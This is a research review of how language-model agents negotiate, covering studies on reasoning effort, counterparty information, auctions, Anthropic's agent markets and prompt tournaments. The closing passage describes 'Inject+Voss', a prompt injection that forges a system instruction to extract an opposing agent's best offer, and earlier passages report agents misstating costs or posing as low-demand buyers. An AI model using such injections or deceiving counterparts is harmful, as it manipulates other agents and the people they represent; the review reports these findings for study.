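These scores don't measure whether reasoning wins an agent a larger share. Clean Up has no shares to win, and the balloon score penalises an uneven result. In Deal or No Deal, the score can be perfect even if one player gives everything away, as long as the other player values what it receives. The experiments also never paired an agent that reasons with one that doesn't.

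In the balloon game, the player who spoke first usually did better, although the rules gave it no other advantage. Hakimov and colleagues attribute this to its first proposal, which acts as an anchor, and to its habit of repeating that proposal. With reasoning on, the first player's lead over the second fell from 24 to 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and from 10 to 2 for Claude 4. It stayed at about 14 for GPT-5 and rose slightly for Qwen-3, from 28 to 29. So reasoning sometimes helped the player in the weaker position more, at least in these games between copies of the same model.

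Agents that complete deals at similar rates can differ widely in how much they profit from them. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) tested 13 language-model agents. Among those with deal rates of at least 97%, surplus efficiency, the benchmark's measure of the value an agent captured, ranged from 0.522 for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 0.694 for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of GPT-5's gain in Deal or No Deal came from completing more deals, and a model could make the same gain while remaining easy to exploit.

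### Evidence that the models adapt

Hakimov and colleagues argue that reasoning makes models adapt their strategy, rather than just making their text look thoughtful. The best support for this is that the reasoning versions changed what they disclosed to suit the goal they were given. In the English games of Deal or No Deal, GPT-5 with reasoning shared its exact values in 19 of 20 cooperative games, where sharing can only help, and in none of the games where each player pursued its own points. Without reasoning, GPT-5 also shared its values less often when the goal changed, going from 19 games to 4. Reasoning made a bigger difference for GPT-5-mini, which went from 17 games to none with reasoning but only from 12 to 9 without it.

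The models were not more deceptive with reasoning switched on. Claude 4 misrepresented its preferences in 5 of the 20 self-interested games without reasoning and in none with it. GPT-5 did not do so in either mode.

The changes from one proposal to the next also look like adaptation. With reasoning on, GPT-5's early proposals in the balloon game differed a lot, but the differences shrank quickly as the players settled on a set. This is consistent with each player opening with what it wanted and then moving towards the other. However, in the available traces, the models noticed which items kept appearing in the other player's proposals but rarely inferred more than that.

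Other parts of the argument are weaker. Hakimov and colleagues split the reasoning into steps at cue words such as "maybe" and "however", expecting good players to reach a conclusion with fewer restarts. They found no uniform relationship between restarts and scores. They also analyzed only the reasoning before a model's first message, so their analysis doesn't cover how the model responded to the other player's later moves.

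They then used GPT-5 to judge whether the other models' traces showed that the model recognised both its own role as a player and the existence of another player. Of the games in which more than half of the traces did, 60% scored above 50, compared with 33% of the other games. Confusion about roles plausibly causes bad play, but a weak model could also be confused and play badly for separate reasons.

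### Loops and long traces

Longer reasoning was not always better. Hakimov and colleagues also used GPT-5 to check 309 transcripts from the other models for loops, which they defined as the same thought or action occurring at least three times. Loops appeared in 0.2% of traces from Claude 4, 0.3% from GPT-OSS, 34% from the fine-tuned Llama, about 54% from Nemotron and 60% from Qwen-3.

The researchers conclude that loops reduce performance, and Llama and Nemotron did score badly. Qwen-3 is an exception, since it looped the most and still averaged 79 for quality in the sampled games. In one game of Clean Up, it tried to read the current grid at least 19 times in a single trace. The clearest effect of looping on Qwen-3 was longer output, with almost four times as many tokens as the other models. A difficult game could also cause both loops and low scores, so the correlation doesn't show that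 cutting the loops would raise scores.

A long trace can also build on an early mistake. In an Italian game of Deal or No Deal, one copy of Qwen-3 sent the other its values and requested the other's in return. The second copy mistook those values for its own and reasoned for more than 480 lines. To save messages, it then submitted a list without replying, although one short message would have been more useful than all of that reasoning. Every item on its list was worth nothing to it, and the two copies' lists conflicted.

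The language of the reasoning also caused problems. In German and Italian games, the open-weight models almost always reasoned in English, whereas Claude 4 mostly used the language of the game. Nemotron with reasoning on finished none of its 40 German games of Deal or No Deal because it kept writing the final proposal in English. With reasoning off, it finished all 40, but its scores were very low.

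### More reasoning in newer models

A later experiment varied the amount of reasoning instead of switching it on and off. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had copies of GPT-5.2 bargain over a supply contract at low, medium and high reasoning effort, with 240 negotiations at each level. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low. The two sides had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. As in Rubinstein's game, each round of delay reduced the value of a deal.

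| Reasoning effort | Deal rate | Rounds to agreement | Share of possible gains | Share after the cost of delay | Buyer's surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 100% | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 100% | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

More reasoning effort made the agents agree sooner, so they lost less value to delay. Most of that benefit came between low and medium effort, and the further change at high effort was not statistically significant. Neither the total gains before accounting for delay nor the buyer's share changed significantly. The total could not rise much, since GPT-5.2 already captured 97.2% of the possible gains at low effort. The buyer's share is a poor measure of skill here because this was also self-play.

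This effect is much smaller than the one Hakimov and colleagues found for GPT-5, but the experiments differ in both the game and the comparison. GPT-5.2 still reasons at low effort, and it closed every deal at that setting, so extra reasoning could not increase the number of agreements.

Liang and Xu also tested older models that cannot reason at length, and some made much more basic errors. The prompt told both parties to reject any contract that would lose them money. In one set of 60 negotiations per model, with two equally patient parties, one side accepted a loss in 54% of deals between copies of GPT-4o-mini and 17% of deals between copies of Qwen2.5-14B. The rate was 1.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a comparable model that has a reasoning mode. These models differ in many other ways, so reasoning may explain only part of the gap. A program could check each contract for a loss before the agent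 accepts it, since the check takes only a little arithmetic.

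## Turning knowledge of the other side into better offers

A program can reject a contract that loses money, but finding a better one requires a model of the opponent and a way to use it in making offers. In the workflow of Hua and colleagues, agents usually formed accurate beliefs about their partner's values, and a fixed procedure turned those beliefs into proposals. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can turn such beliefs into proposals on their own. They put the other side's priorities in the prompt, so the agents didn't have to work them out.

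### What an informed seller gained

The agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale: price, delivery time, down payment, trade-in value, model, colour, interior, warranty, service plan and accessories. Each agent's private utility function was a weighted sum of these terms, and the researchers drew new random weights for every negotiation. Buyers always wanted a lower price and sellers a higher one, but their preferences on terms such as the model could agree or clash. Utility ran from 0 for the worst contract within an agent's permitted range to 1 for its ideal contract. A failed negotiation was worth no more than that worst contract, so both sides had reason to reach a deal.

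Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers, played both sides in 100 negotiations per condition. An informed agent saw the other side's preferences sorted into "critical", "important" and "flexible", without the exact weights. The reported utilities are averages over completed deals. The last two columns below show these averages multiplied by the deal rate, so each failed negotiation counts as zero.

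| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Failed negotiations | Buyer, failures as 0 | Seller, failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.566 | 0.388 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.586 | 0.387 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.561 | 0.314 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.627 | 0.360 |

Surprisingly, the seller did worse when only it knew the other side's priorities (third row). Its utility fell from 0.446 to 0.402, while the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719, and failed negotiations rose from 13% to 22%. The seller seems to have used the information to please the buyer.

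When failed negotiations are counted, the buyer's advantage disappears, because its better deals were offset by more negotiations that ended without a deal. The seller's loss grows from 0.044 to 0.074. But the rise in failures could be chance, because the same setup with two uninformed agents failed 13% of the time in Cosentino and colleagues' first experiment and 5% in their second.

In a replication with DeepSeek-R1, when only the seller was informed, the buyer's utility again rose by 0.070, but the failure rate barely changed (11% without the information and 10% with it). The seller's utility fell by 0.016, which is well within the range of chance. Both models therefore support the claim that the information did not help the seller, but the evidence that it hurt the seller is weaker.

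The seller did not have to discover the right strategy, because the prompts instructed informed agents to treat the other side's critical items as leverage, demand something in return for every concession, and leave the other side just enough to accept. However, the prompts also told every agent that making a deal was important and, in later turns, to converge. Some of the accommodation may come from these instructions.

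Buyers did better than sellers in every condition, but the scale may explain part of that gap. A seller's ideal price was $55,000, which no buyer was allowed to pay. At the highest price both could accept, $45,000, the seller got only two thirds of its range, while at the lowest, $25,000, the buyer got 80% of its own. It is therefore safer to compare results down a column of the table than between buyer and seller.

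### Accurate beliefs and unpaid concessions

The seller's poor results do not seem to come from misunderstanding the buyer. Another language model read the agents' reasoning traces and extracted each belief about the other side, such as that the seller wanted a higher price. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important terms and got the direction right. By the middle of a negotiation, about 70% of the beliefs informed buyers had expressed were correct. Sellers' accuracy rose more slowly but also ended well above that of uninformed agents. In one trace, before anyone had made an offer, the buyer named the seller's three real priorities: a higher price, a sedan and an annual service plan.

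This standard is easy to meet, though. The informed agents had the answers in their prompts, so an accurate trace mostly shows that the model read the list and treated it as relevant. Uninformed agents also did better than chance, which is some evidence of inference, but guessing that a seller wants a higher price takes little inference.

Cosentino and colleagues compared each new offer with the same agent's previous one to find out what the agents did with their beliefs. They rescaled the numerical terms so that the agent's permitted range ran from 0 to 1, then calculated two scores.

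The first score, concession, measures how far the agent moves its offer towards what it thinks the other side wants. For each term mentioned in the trace, d is +1 if the agent believes the other side wants more of it and −1 if the agent believes the other side wants less. Δ is the change in that term between offers. The concession is the sum of max(0, d × Δ) over those terms, so moves in the opposite direction count as zero.

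The second score, own gain, is the average change in the offer on the K terms that the agent itself weights most heavily. A change counts as positive when it is in the direction the agent prefers.

Suppose a seller's two priorities are a high price and a high down payment, and it cuts its price by 0.10, which is $3,000 on its $30,000 range. Δ is then −0.10. The seller believes the buyer wants a lower price, so d is −1 and the concession is 0.10. If the down payment stays the same, the seller's own gain is (−0.10 + 0)/2 = −0.05. If the same offer also raises the down payment by 0.20, the gain is (−0.10 + 0.20)/2 = +0.05. The concession is the same in both cases, but the seller benefits only in the second, because the higher down payment more than makes up for the lower price.

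When an agent made a concession in the Qwen3 negotiations, its own gain on that turn was usually close to zero or negative. Own gain was lowest for the informed agent when only one side had information. With DeepSeek-R1, sellers again had negative own gain in every condition, while buyers' own gain was sometimes slightly positive.

An offer with a negative score can still be a good move. Most haggling consists of asking for too much and then slowly asking for less, so a seller who opens at $45,000 and comes down to $42,000 in small steps has a negative own gain at every step and may still get an excellent price. The measure also doesn't count anything the other side concedes in return in its next message. And because it doesn't account for how much each priority is worth, it can score a bad trade as a good one.

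The final contracts are better evidence that sellers gave things away. When the two sides wanted different options on terms such as the model, interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior do not appear to have charged much more for the car in return. The average price was within $1,000 of the price in deals where the buyer gave way.

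### The pull of the first number

In 123 negotiations over a sedan, Cosentino and colleagues found that the opening price strongly predicted the final one, while the weight each agent placed on price barely did. They take this as a sign that the models anchor on a number and adjust it instead of looking for good trades.

A correlation between first and last offers can have causes other than anchoring. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract game, the buyer privately knows whether demand is high or low. When the buyer moved first, the correlation between the opening and final quantity was 0.91 overall, but only 0.35 among high-demand buyers and 0.31 among low-demand buyers. Most of the overall correlation arose because buyers with high demand sensibly asked for more units from the start, which has nothing to do with anchoring. The correlation for payments was stronger within the two groups, at 0.69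 and 0.63, but the researchers also varied the parties' patience, which could have affected both the first and the last payment.

In the car game, the weak influence of the price weights rules out one such explanation, but a firm test would set the opening price at random. Results from trained models give some indirect support for anchoring. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained seller models on outcomes in a similar game. The two largest learned to open most negotiations with an offer that covered about 70% of the terms, at values that favoured the seller.

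### A template for trading concessions

A reminder might help a model that identifies what the other side wants but concedes it without getting anything in return. Cosentino and colleagues tried this with a template that both agents had to fill in before every offer. It required a term to concede, a term to demand in return, and a package combining the two.

The measure of success was the distance between the final deal and the nearest Pareto-efficient one on the two parties' utility scales. Among informed Qwen3 agents, this distance was 0.053 without the template and 0.058 with it, which is no real change. Failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, but with 100 negotiations per condition, this could also be chance. DeepSeek-R1's results were similar, with distances of 0.074 and 0.066 and failure rates of 11% and 13%.

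Telling both Qwen3 agents each other's priorities had a larger effect than the template, reducing the distance from 0.084 to 0.053 when no template was used. The pair therefore used the information to create value, even though an informed seller could not use it to claim more.

One exchange shows how the template could go wrong. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it could include the accessories but would need the allowance to return to $5,000. Each message proposed a reasonable trade on its own, but the seller refused the allowance the buyer had just asked for and didn't build on the rest of the offer.

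The template included an instruction to propose a trade in the current turn, but none to calculate what the package was worth, compare it with other packages or predict the reply. The agents that received it were already reasoning at length. Its failure is therefore good evidence against this template but much weaker evidence against prompting in general. Both sides always used the template together, so the experiment also cannot show whether it would help one agent against an opponent not using it. Cosentino and colleagues suggest explicit search over sequences of offers, or training on whole negotiations, as more promising remedies.

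### Newer models that press their advantage

Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 are both from 2025. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) found almost the opposite problem in some newer models. The study tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, all at low reasoning effort and mostly in self-play, and varied how much each agent knew about the others.

In the trading game, two agents swap units of two resources. Each agent has plenty of one and prefers the other. An agent with "coarse" information knows which resource its partner prefers, while an agent with "full" information knows exactly what each unit is worth to its partner.

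For example, in a market built by their rules, Agent A has three units of X and one of Y, and values each unit of X at 45 and each unit of Y at 55. Agent B has one unit of X and three of Y, and values each unit of X at 95 and each unit of Y at 5.

| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives 3 X for 3 Y | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| A gives 1 X for 3 Y | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If A knows only that B prefers X, the obvious proposal is an equal swap, which creates the most total value. If A knows the exact values, it can calculate that B still gains from giving up three Y for one X. A then earns four times as much, but the pair's total falls by a third.

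Several strong models realised less of the possible gains with full information than with coarse information. GPT-6 Sol fell from 97.7% to 90.8% and GPT-5.1 from 97.2% to 88.4%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse. Erdogan and colleagues counted "extractive" counteroffers, which raise the proposer's gain while lowering both the partner's gain and the total. In markets where the second agent had more to gain from such offers, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 of them per negotiation with coarse information and 1.50 with full information. The second agent's share of the possible gains rose by 11.1 points, and the first agent's fell by 22.5.

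Other models captured more of the possible gains with full information. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1% to 85.6% and GPT-6 Luna from 68.9% to 79.0%, and with Sonnet both agents benefited. These models had been missing good trades, and exact values helped them find better ones. Luna also made more extractive counteroffers, but its better trades outweighed the damage. The effect of full information also depended on the models in mixed pairs. Sonnet 5 paired with Grok 4.3 gained 10.8 to 23.8 points, depending on the market, while GPT-5.1 paired with Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 9.6 points in markets where one side had more opportunity to extract.

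The result also changed in harder games with ten resources, where there are far more possible swaps and trading away everything one has in abundance no longer creates the most value. Full information helped nine of the ten models, and GPT-6 Sol did about equally well with or without it. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with full information when there were two resources, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. This fits the car negotiations, where information also brought the pair closer to an efficient deal over ten terms.

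The prompts may explain some of the contrast with Qwen3. Erdogan and colleagues told their agents to look for the most profitable deal the partner would accept, and said that equal gains and quick agreement were not objectives. They also gave detailed instructions for calculating and comparing trades. The agents in the car game did not have the other side's exact values to use in such calculations.

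### Bargaining over a single price

The second game of Erdogan and colleagues is closer to ordinary haggling. A buyer and seller bargain over one item in two, four or six messages, with 30 negotiations in each condition. With coarse information, they know that a mutually profitable price exists, and with full information, they know both reservation prices.

The score in this game is the product of the buyer's and seller's gains, scaled so that an even split scores 1 and a failed negotiation scores 0. If the seller's limit is 60 and the buyer's is 100, a price of 80 scores 1 and a price of 99 scores about 0.10, although both prices realise the full gains from trade of 40. A low score can therefore mean that the pair lost value by failing to agree, or only that one party took most of the gains.

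In six-message negotiations, full information raised Grok 4.7's deal rate from 80% to 100% but lowered its score from 0.71 to 0.17. No surplus was lost, but whoever moved first got most of it. Grok sellers captured 98.7% of the surplus when they opened and 17.4% when the buyer did.

Game theory predicts something close to this. The party that speaks first also makes the last offer, in message five, which the other can only accept or refuse. Delay doesn't reduce either party's profit in this game. A seller who speaks first and knows the buyer's limit is 100 can therefore wait until message five and ask for 99, since a buyer who refuses makes no profit.

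GPT-5.1 showed signs of the same strategy. With full information, 17 of its 30 negotiations reached a final offer in message five, compared with 5 of 30 with coarse information. In 13 of those 17, the agent demanded more than it had in its previous offer. This looks like planning around the deadline, though negotiations that last until message five may also be the more contentious ones. Claude Opus 5.5 had the same information and mostly split the surplus evenly, with an average score of 0.92 among its agreements. The scores can't show whether it failed to notice its advantage or chose not to use it.

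Erdogan and colleagues also gave full information to only one side, the closest match to the informed car seller. In two-message negotiations where the seller made the only offer, the seller gained more with all ten models when only it had full information than when both sides had coarse information. When the buyer made the only offer, informing the seller left the seller's gains unchanged or lower for nine of the ten models. The comparison is slightly unfair to the buyer, who in the one-sided condition no longer knew that a profitable price existed.

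These sellers did what the car sellers could not, but their task was much easier. A seller who makes one offer and knows the buyer's limit only has to name a price just below that limit. The car seller had to decide which of ten terms to give up and what to ask for in return, and predict how the buyer would react. The researchers did not test one-sided information in the trading game, so their results don't show whether newer models would do better in the car seller's position.

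Even newer models sometimes acted against their own reasoning. In 13 negotiations without full information, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a price that would have lost it money, and in 11 of them it wrote in its explanation that it should refuse. One buyer with a limit of 41.4 accepted 55, then calculated that this would lose 13.6 and concluded that it should reject the offer. The required output format probably contributed, because it put the decision before the reasoning. That order had also failed to help in Wei and colleagues' arithmetic tests.

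False statements can also give an agent wrong beliefs about its opponent. In one mixed negotiation, a Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that 25 was below its cost. In its private reasoning, the buyer then estimated the seller's cost at somewhat above 25. The buyer raised its offer to 26, which would have earned the seller 3.6, but the seller refused and both got nothing.

### Auctions without a second chance

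The largest losses that Erdogan and colleagues report come from auctions, which involve no negotiation. Three buyers and three sellers each name one price at the same time. The auction pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on, as long as the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Each of these pairs trades at the midpoint between its bid and asking price.

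Full information lowered the realised gains of all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 94.6% to 64.1% of the possible gains, Grok 4.7 from 97.4% to 62.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from about 97% to 78%. The pairings were nearly perfect, since each model would have realised more than 99% of the possible gains if every profitable pair had traded.

The trouble was that both sides tried to use the same information. Suppose the buyer values the item at 100, it costs the seller 60, and both know this. The buyer bids 70 because the seller could profitably accept it, and the seller asks for 90 because the buyer could profitably pay it. They don't trade, so together they miss out on a gain of 40. The auction doesn't let them see the gap and move closer, as they could in a conversation, so these results measure how greedily the models price more than how well they negotiate.

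A smaller auction experiment, with four models and 15 markets, also tested whether knowledge helps the side that has it. All participants knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but only one side knew the exact numbers. The informed side got a larger share of the realised gains with every model. This is evidence that the models used the information, but not that they always gained by doing so, because a larger share of a smaller total can be a smaller amount.

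### Inferring demand from an order

Real opponents rarely list their priorities. Theory describes two ways of dealing with hidden information, signalling and screening, and Liang and Xu compared models with both.

In their game, the ideal order is 80 units if demand is high and 40 if it is low. A high-demand buyer can pay more, so it has a reason to pose as a low-demand one. To do that convincingly, it has to order fewer units than it wants. A buyer whose demand really is low can signal this by ordering slightly fewer than 40, which makes the imitation more costly. A seller who moves first can screen buyers by offering a contract for a large order that only a high-demand buyer would accept. If the buyer refuses, the seller learns that demand is low, and the two agree in the next round.

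The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes its best move given its beliefs and updates those beliefs correctly from the other's moves. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 2,160 negotiations against copies of themselves. Buyers who moved first came close to the benchmark, asking for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average instead of screening buyers. That is roughly halfway between the two ideal orders, too few for a high-demand buyer and too many for a low-demand one.

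The negotiations took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. But they took no more rounds when the seller opened than when the buyer did, so the failure to screen can't explain most of the delay. When the buyer opened, the two sides often started with a suitable quantity and spent the extra rounds haggling over the price.

The buyers also showed signs of strategic pretence. Another language model classified their messages and private reasoning, and judged that high-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 13.8% of their turns, while low-demand buyers posed as high-demand ones in 1.3%. These labels are approximate, since people did not check them. In theory, impatient buyers should pretend more, because they have more to lose once the seller knows their demand is high. But high-demand buyers pretended in 9.2% of turns when they were least patient relative to the seller,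 and in 17.8% when both sides were patient. The buyers seem to have understood why one might hide high demand, but not when it matters most.

The models also gained less from a strong position than the theory allows. When the seller was much more patient, buyers got 40% of the surplus, compared with about 13% in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, buyers got 71%, compared with about 91% in equilibrium. Grok 4.7 behaved very differently in the price game, but in that game both sides knew everything and delay carried no penalty.

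Playing closer to the equilibrium did not make a model a better bargainer, because an equilibrium strategy is only guaranteed to be the best reply to an opponent who also plays the equilibrium. Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max with one another as both buyer and seller. Gemini's results as a buyer were the furthest from the equilibrium, but it did best against the other two, with 67% of the surplus as a buyer and 48% as a seller. It typically proposed an efficient quantity and opened by claiming 82% to 92% of the surplus. These opening offers may not explain its success, because the experiment did not vary them separately, but such a demanding first offer does not require inferring the buyer's demand.

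## How much an agent's instructions matter compared with its model

If Gemini 3 Pro does well because it opens by claiming most of the surplus, the owner of another model might get the same benefit by adding "open high and concede slowly" to the prompt. That would be cheaper than using a stronger model or longer reasoning. Several experiments have tested how much an agent's instructions matter, and their results seem to conflict.

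### One office market, run four times

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025, in which Claude models did all the buying and selling for 69 employees of its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers shaped the agent's prompt, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting the employees.

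Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The employees exchanged goods from only one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after filling in a survey.

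Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the comparison is fairly trustworthy. In the mixed markets, employees completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku, a large difference given that the average employee took part in only about 5.4 deals in the real market.

Opus also got better prices. Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20. For the 44 items that Haiku sold in one mixed market and Opus sold in the other, Opus earned $3.64 more. The same buyer got a broken folding bike for $38 when Haiku was selling it and $65 when Opus was. These estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they could overstate the effect if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

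Opus's better prices only moved value from the other side to its owner. Its extra deals could be new value, but an Opus agent that buys a bike also prevents another agent from buying it. The agents made 782 deals across all four markets, with 186 in the real one and an average of about 199 in each of the other three. There is therefore no sign that agents made fewer deals in markets that included Haiku, although one of those three markets was also all-Opus. An employee who switched from Haiku to Opus may have gained largely at their colleagues' expense.

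The employees barely noticed the difference. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. People who can't tell a good deal from a mediocre one will have trouble learning from experience which instructions work.

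### Telling an agent to be tough

Some employees wanted a friendly agent because they would be trading with colleagues. One told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify who had asked for aggressive bargaining. The table compares the estimated effects of those requests and of the model. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the true effect were zero.

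| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price the seller received | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95, allowing for asking prices (p = 0.275) |
| Price the buyer paid | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

Anthropic concludes that model quality mattered much more than instructions. The price estimates favor this conclusion, but those for instructions are imprecise. A p-value of 0.778 for a difference of $0.56 implies a 95% confidence interval from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as Opus did without this test detecting it. The two estimates for the chance of a sale are close, and neither is statistically significant.

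The employees also chose their own instructions, so those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. Items from aggressive sellers sold for about $6 more, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average. Adjusting for asking prices gives the $0.95 in the table. (Anthropic gives this figure in dollars but describes the outcome as a fraction of the range between the asking and minimum prices, so its exact meaning is unclear.) The adjustment makes sense if aggressive sellers owned more valuable things. But an asking price also anchors the negotiation, and setting a high one is a large part of bargaining hard. If some of the $26 was a tactic, the adjustment removes part of the effect Anthropic wanted to measure.

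The weak results don't seem to come from agents ignoring their instructions. One employee asked his agent to write like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it wrote about droughts and dust storms while selling a plush dog. But an agent can adopt a style without settling at different prices.

### What the agents didn't know about their owners

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more controlled follow-up experiment, in which the company varied the instructions itself. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then went onto a trading floor to find them a book they would enjoy. Anthropic later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

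This is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because Anthropic could change the instructions without changing the owner. The instructions still had some effect. Agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better, according to a Financial Times report retold in 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026). Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their owners' lists so that everyone would get one.

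The market as a whole fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their owners, and less because they traded poorly. To measure this, Anthropic had each employee rank ten books and compared the order with the ranking by that employee's agent. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs, while guessing would get 50% on average.

An agent that misranks its owner's preferences can trade well and still leave its owner worse off. Suppose it holds a novel and another agent offers a history book. If it wrongly believes that its owner prefers history, it will accept, and may give up something else to get the book. A longer interview with the owner might correct the ranking, but tougher bargaining can't. Most of the earlier experiments gave each agent its exact values or price limit, so this kind of loss could not occur in them.

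Even correct information can weaken an agent's bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues had buyer agents with different budgets negotiate for the same products. Agents with high budgets compromised more readily, although their instructions were to get the lowest possible price, and agents with lower budgets got significantly larger discounts. The number in the prompt seems to have influenced them more than the instruction did. (More capable models also earned more as sellers and saved more as buyers, as in Project Deal.)

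An owner could take advantage of this by understating the budget to the agent. As with any offer below what the buyer would pay, this risks losing a worthwhile deal.

### When people write the strategy themselves

The strongest evidence that it matters who writes an agent's prompt comes from *Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra. Each participant wrote one prompt for an agent buying a used 2020 Toyota Camry and one for an agent selling it, and could simulate as many negotiations as they liked before submitting the prompts. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal created $4,000 in gains from trade.

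Participants earned a bonus equal to their average surplus in the two roles, divided by 1,000, so a participant whose agents always split the gains evenly would earn $2. Since everyone had the same goal, differences in what they wanted from the car should not have affected the results. Even so, participants' individual characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, explained 63%.

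According to the abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026), who designs an agent matters as much as, and often more than, shared information or code. The agents had no information about their designers' gender or personality, but these traits still helped predict the results, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. The traits presumably influenced how people wrote their prompts. Although the agents used similar software, their outcomes varied at least as much as those of people bargaining directly.

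Imas and colleagues also report that better models made "not much of a difference". This seems to contradict Anthropic's results, but how much a better model helps depends on which models are compared and on the task. The Camry game had a single price and two fixed outside options, and outcomes clustered at zero surplus and at an even split. A stronger model has less room to improve on an even split there than in an office market, where it also has to find trading partners and judge the value of hundreds of unrelated items.

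The 63% is not directly comparable to Anthropic's dollar figures either, because a share of variation depends on how much each factor varies in the experiment. If everyone's agent runs on the same model, the model explains none of the variation, even if replacing it would help everyone. Embeddings can also contain hundreds of numbers, enough to fit some chance differences between prompts, so the figure would be more convincing if it came from predictions for prompts not used to fit the relationship.

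### A tournament of prompts

A much larger set of negotiations gives some idea of which instructions go with which results. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. The rental and job negotiations each covered several issues.

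The researchers used GPT-4.5 to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a focus on one's own interests). They measured how these scores related to results, including in negotiations over several issues.

| Prompt emphasises | Deal rate | Own points in a completed deal | Joint value of a completed deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Higher | Lower | No significant difference |
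| Dominance | No significant difference | Higher | Lower |

Warm agents earned more points overall because they closed more deals, even though they got less from each one. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about a later version of the study with over 180,000 negotiations, therefore oversimplifies the result by saying that warm agents consistently beat ruthless ones. How much warmth helps depends on how often negotiations would otherwise fail.

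The press release also describes some of the prompts. "The Art of the Deal" told its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning, and the other agents often walked away. "Therapist 2.0" told its agent to put building rapport first, then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. That agent did well at reaching deals, creating value and claiming it. Its prompt combined a friendly manner with a demanding goal, so calling it just "friendly" or "aggressive" would leave out part of the strategy.

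The prompt that claimed the most value, "Inject+Voss", worked by deception. Its agent sent a message that looked like a system instruction, which told the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answer would stay hidden. The agent then responded to any offer worse than the best and final one by asking how it was supposed to do that. The other agents rated these negotiations among the least satisfying in the competition. The method also depends on the opponent's model, because it gains nothing if the other agent recognises the false instruction and refuses to answer.

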